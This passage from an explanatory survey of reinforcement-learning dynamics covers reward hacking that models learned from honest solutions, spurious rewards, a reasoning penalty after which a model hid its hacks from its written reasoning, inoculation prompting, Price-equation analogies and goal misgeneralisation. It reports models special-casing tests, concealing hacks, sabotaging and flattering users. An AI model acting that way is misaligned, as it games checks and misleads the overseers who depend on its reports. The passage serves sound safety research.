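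### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Training can strengthen unwanted reasoning even if every final answer is good, when the prompt used in training differs from the one that produced the output. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with programming problems that each came with a list of tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, and they counted any program that did so as a hack.

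They first gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing incorrect tests, and it produced hacks 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept ones that were not hacks, and had a language model screen them again. Azarbal also checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed. The final training set had 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and an honest program. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

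The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the original prompt stayed in place during training, hacking became less common, as one would expect from training on honest programs. The programs were equally honest in both cases, so the difference came from the change of prompt.

The reasoning in the examples is a likely explanation. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one, the model considered building a special case and then wrote the correct program. This focus on tests was natural under the prompt that produced the traces, but training on them without that prompt taught the model to think about passing the tests even when nobody asked it to. Its reasoning became more like that of a model that hacks, which apparently made its final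 programs more like a hacking model's too.

Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have no visible connection to it. This usually requires the two models to share an origin. To test this explanation, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before training. But for every model, training without the original prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

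One suggested experiment is to remove the reasoning and train only on the programs. If the effect comes from the reasoning, it should then mostly disappear. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, but the post does not report one. It also does not show whether the effect would last in a longer run. One commenter expected more training on honest programs to reduce hacking eventually, perhaps to below its original rate.

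Another commenter distinguished reinforcing the text of a line of reasoning from reinforcing the internal process that produced it. An update makes the same tokens more likely through whichever weight change does so most easily, and that change may not strengthen the process that originally wrote them. The experiment is good evidence about the text but weaker evidence about the process, even though Alex Turner, one of its supervisors, had predicted this kind of result from the idea that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it.

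Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models hack today. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and deliberately changed the prompt. But another training method might also lead a model to reason more about hacking, and so to hack more, even if the grader caught every hack.

### Gains from random scores

A score can strengthen a habit even if it contains no information about the habit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of useless reward. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and rewards for answers matching an incorrect label raised it by 24.1. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. The useless rewards often failed to help models from other families, such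 as Llama and OLMo.

Their explanation begins with Qwen's existing habit of writing out computer code as part of its reasoning without running it. Solutions that included code were more often right. The share of solutions with code rose from about 65% before training to over 90% afterwards, even when the rewards were useless. Training had apparently made this strategy more common without teaching the model any new mathematics.

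Random rewards should have no effect on average, because upward and downward pushes cancel. But GRPO usually includes *clipping*, which stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit has no effect. Clipping can thus favour whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared.

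*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar effect in training with useful rewards. Each reasoning pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable during training, while the mix of patterns changed, mostly through changes to a small number of critical tokens. If one pattern works much better than the others, any training pressure that happens to favour it will raise accuracy.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, challenged the result, arguing that Qwen had probably seen the benchmark during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. It could not do this for questions from a benchmark released after the model. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers,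 which would not help with problems it had never seen.

A separate critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), argued that several papers of this kind had understated how well the models performed before training. Some of the reported gains might therefore reflect better formatting or different test settings. These objections weaken the claim that useless rewards improve mathematical reasoning, but they partly support the possibility that such rewards bring out something the model had already learned.

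### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers may penalise hacking to prevent it, but the penalty can also strengthen the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

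During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a good measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became about 10% less common.

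Penalising a shortcut can train a model to stop mentioning it rather than stop using it, because advantages depend on differences between scores. Suppose a rollout that uses the shortcut scores 1 if the reasoning doesn't mention it and 0.5 if it does. Both kinds of rollout use the shortcut, so the difference between their scores only favours leaving it unmentioned. An honest attempt without the shortcut also avoids the penalty, but on a hard problem it may fail and score 0.

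In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A penalty on answers alone might also have changed the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. It evidently had little such effect here, though one pair of small runs can't rule it out elsewhere. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

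KL penalties may also put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute linked these penalties to unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A KL penalty could favour reasoning that looks like the starting model's even after the model's actions have changed.

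### Changing the instructions instead of the score

The perfect-labels experiment made a model worse by changing the prompt between sampling and training. Two remedies for hacking also work by changing prompts, without changing the scores.

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and removes the instruction afterwards. For example, a developer who knows that some tests are easy to cheat might tell the model that special-casing them is acceptable in this exercise. The instruction already makes cheating likely, so reinforcing cheating requires less change to what the model does without the instruction. One way to picture this is through the cross term, since reinforcing cheating with permission has less effect on cheating without it if the model represents the two differently.

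*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) describes a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish. When that instruction was removed after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The instruction had already led it to answer in Spanish, so training mainly taught it to use capitals.

Anthropic tested the method in 2025 on models that had learned to hack its production coding environments and had also begun to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. Stating briefly in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the models still hacked in more than 99% of cases during training. The benefit is harder to estimate in other settings. In Black and colleagues' reproduction with open models, the models consistently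 hacked but did not consistently misbehave in other ways, so the method had less to prevent.

The main drawback is that the model keeps hacking in the training environment, and it learns little about the real task from an exercise it can pass by cheating. It may also cheat later if a user's instructions resemble the ones used in training. And the developers have to anticipate the behaviour well enough to describe it.

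*Recontextualisation*, as Azarbal describes it, samples outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforces them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. The model thus practises behaving well even when the instructions would allow it to behave badly. The perfect-labels experiment did the reverse, sampling outputs under a prompt that encouraged hacking and training the model on them with that encouragement removed.

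| | Prompt when sampling | Prompt when updating | Intended or observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | Neutral | More hacking |
| Inoculation prompting | Permits hacking | Permits hacking | Less spread to prompts without permission |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages hacking | More tolerant | Less hacking, even with permission |

The table shows inoculation prompting as used in reinforcement learning. In imitation training, the outputs may come from elsewhere, and developers add the instruction only for the update.

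*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports that recontextualization kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests, lie to users or flatter them, even though the training signal rewarded these behaviours. It can also reduce misbehaviour during training, because the sampling prompt discourages it. But the outputs are sampled under a different prompt from the one used in the update, so the usual cancellation of credit errors does not apply. Training could therefore also strengthen any other habit that the sampling prompt encourages, such as excessive caution. Training a model to hold back when its instructions are permissive might also make it worse at following instructions in general.

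*Steering RL training*, a benchmark of interventions against hacking, compares each intervention with ordinary training in an environment that has no loophole. A successful intervention should produce a model that hacks no more often than the model trained without the loophole and performs at least as well on the task.

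## Selection for a trait that is not passed on

Reinforcing the rollouts that show a trait does not guarantee that later rollouts will show it. A similar problem arises in evolution, where selection changes a population only as far as offspring inherit the favoured trait. If some sheep have the heaviest fleeces only because they had the best pasture, breeding from them will not make the flock's fleeces heavier. Biologists can separate the effects of selection and inheritance exactly, and part of their method also applies to a model in training.

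### The Price equation

The most general tool is an equation that George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. It compares two groups, usually called parents and offspring, and divides the change in a trait's average value into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

The symbol z is a parent's value of the trait. If the trait is present or absent, z is 1 or 0, and its average is the share of the population that has the trait. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its share of the offspring generation divided by its share of the parent generation, so the average of w is 1. Δz is the average value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value, and E is an average over all parents.

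The covariance term measures selection and is positive when parents with the trait leave more offspring than average. The other term measures transmission, the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with more weight on parents that have many offspring. This term is zero if offspring always match their parents. If offspring tend to lose the trait, it is negative and can outweigh a positive covariance.

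The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Gardner recounts that critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that the equation provides a general definition of selection. A forecast also requires knowing how the trait affects fitness and how faithfully parents pass it on.

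### A high-scoring trait that becomes rarer

Suppose a trait appears in 20% of a model's rollouts. Those rollouts score 0.9 on average and the rest score 0.6, so the overall average is 0.66. If a training method replaces the rollouts with copies made in proportion to their scores, the trait's new share is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.66, or 27.3%. Selection has therefore added 7.3 percentage points.

But suppose only 70% of the copies of rollouts with the trait keep it, and no other copies gain it. Transmission then lowers the share by 8.2 percentage points, from 27.3% to 19.1% (27.3% × 0.7). The trait is now rarer than it was before selection, even though it raises the average score by half.

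The trait must survive in about 73% of the copies (20 / 27.3) to hold its share at 20%. This equals the overall average score divided by the average score of rollouts with the trait (0.66 / 0.9).

This break-even point rises as the trait spreads, because the trait raises the average score. With these scores, it is about 67% for a very rare trait and 90% for one that 70% of rollouts show. Suppose the trait starts at a 20% share. If 70% of copies keep it, its share drops to 12.3% after 20 rounds of copying and levels off at 10% rather than falling to zero. If 90% of copies keep it, its share climbs but stops at 70%. Imperfect copying can therefore limit how common a trait becomes, even when selection is strong enough to make it spread at first.

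The result is also sensitive to the assumption that no other copies gain the trait. Rollouts without the trait produce nearly three-quarters of the copies. If 1.25% of those copies gained the trait, its share would stay at 20%.

### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simpler formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the amount by which the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* identifies it with the covariance term of the Price equation. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Alan Robertson reached that covariance formula independently in 1966 while working on dairy farming. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences whose effects add up. The response is the change in the next generation's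 average, which equals the selection differential multiplied by the heritability. For example, if a flock's fleeces average 4 kg, the chosen parents' average 5 kg and the heritability is 0.4, the response is 0.4 kg, so the lambs' fleeces should average about 4.4 kg when they are grown.

The rest of the parents' advantage came from things such as pasture, which they do not pass on. *The Price Equation Program* similarly divides fitness into a part that depends on inherited genes and an environmental part that is lost in the next generation. In a training run, luck can also give an advantage that is not passed on. A rollout that guesses the right answer scores as well as one that works it out, but a lucky guess provides no method for later rollouts to repeat.

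The breeder's equation assumes that the average would stay the same without selection, but if the method copied every rollout equally, the trait's share would fall from 20% to 14%. The equation still gives the effect of selection. A copy is 70 percentage points more likely to have the trait if the original had it, which corresponds to a heritability of 0.7. Multiplying this by the selection differential of 7.3 points gives an increase of 5.1 points. Adding that to 14% gives 19.1%, as before.

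*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version of the Price equation that divides the change in this second way, by pairing the parents' fitness with their offspring's trait. The two versions give the same total change but different values for the contribution of selection.

| Trait value paired with fitness | Selection (points) | Transmission (points) | Total (points) |
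|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's | +7.3 | −8.2 | −0.9 |
| The offspring's | +5.1 | −6.0 | −0.9 |

Both rows are correct. The figure of 7.3 is the change that selection would produce if copying were perfect, and 5.1 is the difference that selection makes with the imperfect copying that actually occurs. Biologists have argued for decades over which kind of figure should be called a cause. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes how Price and the geneticist Warren Ewens disputed R. A. Fisher's claim that one such term isolates the force of natural selection. It also finds the same kind of decomposition in economics and in theories of learning. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* points out that equations of this type can also include too few or too many terms for the population they describe. Measuring "selection pressure" in a training run would need the same care, since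 its size depends on what the researchers compare the run with.

### When a score depends on companions

Selection can also go wrong because an individual's score depends partly on the others around it. Hens with untrimmed beaks can injure and kill one another in shared cages. A hen that bullies her cage-mates might lay more eggs than they do, so a breeder who picked the best individual layers could end up breeding more bullies and getting fewer eggs overall.

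The poultry geneticist William Muir tested a different way of choosing hens in an experiment that began in 1982. He housed the daughters of each father together in a shared cage and selected or rejected each family as a whole. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996) reports that annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68% to 8.8% between the second and fourth generations, close to the 9.1% of an unselected line whose hens lived alone. Egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because far more hens survived.

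Muir did not run a parallel line selected on individual egg counts, so the experiment shows how well group selection worked without comparing it to individual selection. The speed of the change still suggests that hens differed greatly in their inherited effects on companions, and that selecting whole families made use of those differences.

Gardner explains how to apply the Price equation to such cases. A regression can split an individual's fitness into the effect of its own trait and the effect of its companions' traits. If companions tend to be relatives, as in Muir's cages, a trait that helps them can spread even if it somewhat reduces the individual's own fitness.

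When agents work in a shared environment, one agent can raise its own score by lowering the scores of others. Suppose several agents share a server for running tests, and each gets a score for its own tasks. An agent that takes more than its share of the server will score higher while the others score lower, so training may reinforce a habit that reduces the average score. The rollouts in an ordinary GRPO group do not affect each other's scores. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight do well, a rollout's advantage falls, but its score stays the same.

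Scoring the whole team, as Muir scored whole families, would remove that incentive. It suits copies of a single model particularly well, because they share all their weights, so an update changes every member. But a team score contains less information about which agent's actions helped, which makes credit assignment harder.

### Telling weak selection from weak transmission

Rejection sampling, which trains a model to imitate its own best outputs, is close to the imaginary copying in the example. Developers can measure how often a trait appears in the original outputs, in the outputs they keep and in the trained model's outputs. The change from the original outputs to the kept ones is due to selection, and the change from the kept outputs to the trained model's is due to transmission.

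The distinction between selection and transmission changes how two earlier experiments can be read. The models that learned from examples of corrected answers saw a correction in every example, so selection for correcting was as strong as it could be. The behaviour was still not passed on, and the models mostly left their second answers alone after training. In the perfect-labels experiment, the researchers removed every hack they could find, so selection against hacking was as strong as possible, but hacking still increased.

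In other cases, the problem is selection. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on examples with either few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which scored only outcomes.

| Tool calls in the fine-tuning examples | Rollouts that use a tool after RL (%) | Average calls when a tool is used | Accuracy with tools available (%) |
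|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 75.0 | 1.3 | 67.7 |
| Moderate | 20.8 | 3.0 | 67.7 |
| Many | 5.4 | 6.3 | 66.2 |

The model that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped using tools, while the one that had seen the fewest came to use them in most rollouts. *PRIOR* concludes that tool habits are less likely to last when they are poorly matched to success on the task. In Price equation terms, the covariance between using a tool and scoring well was probably too low in the models that stopped. Better transmission would not have helped them. But in rollouts that did use a tool, the ranking of the three models by number of calls stayed the same during training. Whether a model uses a tool and how many calls it makes when it does are evidently separate traits, and one can persist while the other declines.

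### Trait Selection Decomposition

In reinforcement learning, developers have no set of retained outputs to examine between selection and transmission, which makes the two harder to separate. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) in December 2026 to measure the pressures that make traits more or less common during such training. In their post for Apollo Research, they argue that discussion of these pressures has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give researchers common ground for comparing and testing them. They report verifying the framework empirically across different training pipelines and models.

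Their practical aim is to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. The same information would help developers keep a good trait that is disappearing. If a model checks its work less often because checked rollouts score no higher, training on harder problems might restore the habit. If updates from unrelated tasks are suppressing the habit, changing the mix of tasks would be the better fix.

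TSD also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied environments will favour strategies that work across all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score highly.

Training in varied environments could favour a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, and each adds 3 units of strength to a trick that works only in the current environment and 1 unit to a general strategy. With a single environment, the trick ends up at 3,000 units and the general strategy at 1,000. With the updates split evenly among 100 environments, each trick gets ten updates and ends up at 30 units. The general strategy still reaches 1,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others.

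If only 1% carries over, the general strategy gets about 20 units in each environment and loses to the tricks. It needs about 2% to match them. Variety therefore favours general strategies only if they transfer, though in this example a little transfer is enough.

*Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar prediction with a toy model that formalises part of the behavioural selection model, an account of which motives training favours. In the toy model, more varied training can offset a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. When both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking comes to dominate and runs where it does not is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. A commenter noted that the argument holds only if updates transfer across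 environments. The commenter also highlighted another advantage described in the post, that some motives may do well because they improve their scores faster with practice.

The prediction applies to desirable general strategies too. In the key-and-hammer world, practice on some rules seemed to strengthen a skill that helped with the others. Varied training could similarly strengthen a habit such as checking one's work, if that habit raises scores in most environments.

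### How far the evolutionary analogy holds

A neural network differs from a breeding population in obvious ways. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) notes that a model has no genes and does not reproduce, that training can create new behaviours, and that selection on one behaviour can change others because they share weights. Rollouts vary and receive scores, but they do not reproduce. Although the weights change between rounds, there is only one set of them.

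The Price equation does not strictly need offspring, however. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection and most common learning algorithms from it in a shared form:

change in parameters = M · f + b + noise

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and M determines how far a given force moves the parameters. The bias, b, covers other systematic influences, such as momentum from earlier updates or a pull towards prior values. In a breeding population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, so a trait that doesn't vary cannot respond to selection. When Frank lets the population shrink towards a single point, the slopes become ordinary gradients, and the learning algorithm determines M instead of variation among individuals. The formula therefore also describes updates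 to one network.

This shows that the analogy has a mathematical basis, but Frank calls the result a way of dividing up change rather than an empirical hypothesis. Because the same form fits almost every learning algorithm, it cannot be used to predict whether a particular run will preserve a particular trait.

A version from psychology uses units that are closer to rollouts. Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, treats an animal's learning as selection among its own episodes of behaviour. Suppose an animal divides its time between two food patches and varies the split slightly from trial to trial. If it gets more food on trials when it spends longer at the first patch, the covariance between time there and food is positive, and the animal shifts its time towards that patch. In the theory's main equation, the change in behaviour is the sum of a term proportional to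 this covariance and a residual for every influence other than selection. Food stands in for evolutionary fitness in this theory, and a model's score does not, but the change can be divided into the same two terms in either case.

When the same decomposition is applied to a policy, the replicator equation is the special case in which transmission is perfect. For a single response, the covariance between giving that response and scoring well is its probability times its advantage, which is the term in the replicator equation. With natural gradients and random rewards, *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) finds an additional, mutation-like term. In the earlier example with three responses, this covariance was +0.0034 for the best response, yet the policy gradient changed its probability by −0.0006. The difference belongs in the residual, but it arose because the update favours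 common responses, not because any copy lost a trait.

The residual also differs from biological copying errors. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas a gradient update is calculated from the scores. When an update weakens a trait that scored well, the cause may be systematic, such as the trait's similarity to something that scored badly, and the next update may well weaken it again. The 73% break-even figure therefore has no direct counterpart in a policy-gradient run. A model has no fixed rate of keeping a trait, because the effect of each update depends on the other tasks in the batch, the current probabilities and the algorithm.

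A positive association between a trait and the score is not enough to show that training will make the trait more common. The trait's variance also matters. Gardner shows that the selection term equals this variance times the slope of a line that predicts fitness from the trait. For a trait that is either present or absent, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts with the trait. The variance is 0.16 for a trait in 20% of rollouts and about 0.001 for one in 0.1% of them, so the same benefit to the score changes the rarer trait's share about 1/160 as much.

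Conclusions that rely on actual reproduction are less safe to apply to training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes copies of an agent that all face the same situation in each generation. Only copies that pursue a task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only those that follow a rule of conduct reproduce in the other 20%. If every copy always pursued the task, the line would die out the first time only rule-followers could reproduce. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though copies then reproduce only 68% of the time on average, rather than 80%.

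A policy gradient that rewards the same two actions at the same rates would instead move towards always pursuing the task, because that gives the highest average score and one unlucky round cannot eliminate the policy. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, similarly applies evolutionary results to lines of competing models only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

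Those assumptions are more realistic when developers choose among finished models. *Fixed or just hidden?* notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. Copying a chosen model's weights preserves all its traits, so transmission is essentially perfect until somebody trains the model again.

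## Goal misgeneralisation

Training can teach a behaviour perfectly without determining which goal the behaviour serves. The coin-game agent described earlier could have learned either to run to the right or to go to the coin, because both earned the same reward on every training level.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions. In the situations that training covers, the agent gets the best possible training score. In some new situations, it does very badly by that score but as well as possible by a different one.

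The coin game shows how goal misgeneralisation differs from two other failures. An agent that falls into lava on unfamiliar levels has lost its competence. If the designers wanted the agent to get the coin but rewarded it for touching the end wall, the score was wrong, and the agent would keep earning it after the coin moved. An agent that misgeneralises still clears the obstacles, but it now gets a low score on the measure it was trained on.

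The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction and calls a wrongly specified score "goal misspecification". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur together. They can also be hard to tell apart without the training records. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness first, so those people may have rewarded such advice directly.

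It matters whether an agent has lost competence or learned the wrong goal, because the usual remedy of improving its competence can make the second problem worse. An agent that plans with a better model of the world makes fewer mistakes, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that it also pursues a wrong goal more effectively.

### Why a correct score can leave the goal open

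The argument that this can happen even with perfect scoring has three premises:

1. In the training situations, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing some other goal earn the same score.
2. Training changes the model only through the scores of what it does, so the score cannot favour one of these goals over the other.
3. Something else therefore settles which goal the model learns, such as the features its network picks up most easily, its earlier training, or chance.

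Nothing guarantees that these other influences favour the intended goal, so the model may retain the wrong one.

The first premise is easy to satisfy because many features of the world stay fixed during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Always booking restaurants would have earned the same approval as booking whatever the user preferred, until the user began to prefer video calls. Reward-seeking is another goal that can fit the same scores, since an agent that did whatever it expected to score highly would also have collected the coins.

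Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of the conclusion. Suppose a training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, and a goal very different from the intended one would lead to the same best behaviour there. The method may then produce an agent that pursues the different goal elsewhere. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that any perfect agent may be produced. Real training methods do not treat all perfect agents alike, so the theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not give its probability. How often training produces an agent with the wrong goal depends on the third premise, which only experiments can settle.

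The two goals need not earn exactly the same score either. Suppose they diverge on 1% of training levels, and an agent with the wrong goal scores nothing on those levels and full marks on the rest. Its average is 99% of the maximum, so a training run that ends within 1% of the best score may end with this agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, that an agent with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of levels on which the goals diverge is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

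### The coin experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their version of the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. They always put the coin next to the end wall in training, but in a random reachable place in the test levels.

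On the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end. It had learned to handle new obstacles from varied layouts, but the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps with the coin always on the right, and it misgeneralised too.

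An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it slightly less often. *CoinRun* suggests that a small advantage like this could come merely from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than from attraction to the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The reward function was the same in every run, so the improvement came from the change in the levels.

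The agent might have learned to run to the right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. They had trained the agent with PPO, which also trains a critic, a second model that predicts reward. The critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

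Their maze experiments give some evidence about which goal an agent learns when two goals score equally well in training. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape, although the score had favoured neither. Another agent was trained to find cheese placed at random within a small region in the upper right corner. Heading for the corner did not always earn the reward, yet the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so a weak signal in favour of the intended goal was evidently not enough.

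### Following a bad guide and asking for the value of 6

Researchers built the coin levels to produce this failure. Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that others had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with points for each correct sphere and penalties for wrong ones. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and following it was a good strategy. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent could see its penalties throughout, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is simply a loss of competence.

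Their language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples were also consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question first.

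Gopher's weights did not change, so this result shows only that examples can fit more than one rule. It is little evidence of what reinforcement learning would do. Shah and colleagues also warn that they designed many of their cases to display the failure, so the cases show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is.

### Measuring what an agent prefers

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a more systematic test. They trained many agents on known goals and examined what each one pursued when the goals no longer coincided. The agents were small networks that learned to navigate mazes of eight by eight squares. Each earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost a little reward for every step.

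Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these agents that then trained on a second object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair.

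No choice in these tests was right or wrong, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. To check whether their choices were erratic, as they might have been, Brown and Young used three-quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, and then used the scores to predict the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in an average of 89.73% of pairs. This average also includes 190 further agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

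The 89.73% measures how consistent each agent's choices were. Each prediction used the agent's other choices and no information about its training. An agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds will usually prefer crosses to diamonds too, although nothing in training required this.

The preferences followed three patterns:

- *Shape usually counted for more than colour.* The cross had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent that had trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses. But one that had trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.
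- *Early goals persisted.* An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither.
- *Existing preferences hindered new ones.* An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but preferred crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

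The yellow-gem agent of Langosco and colleagues followed colour, so agents do not always favour shape over colour. The red-diamond agent's behaviour suggests that the preference depends on the particular shape and colour involved.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

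1. The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. A red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of a cross.
2. These values give the probability of each choice. If two objects have values a and b, the probability of reaching the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. To simulate the first stage of training, the method adjusts the ten numbers in small steps that make the rewarded object more likely to be the one reached. An entropy bonus sets a limit. For a lone object, the steps stop raising its value at about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time.
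4. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced and repeats the process with the new object.
5. The final values predict the agent's choices in the test mazes. Brown and Young compared these predictions with the real choices and adjusted 57 settings, shared by all the agents, to reduce the error. Most of the settings control how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.

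A simplified version shows why early goals persist and hinder later ones. Suppose all features start at zero and are learned equally fast, no feature affects another, and training continues until the rewarded object's value reaches 4.

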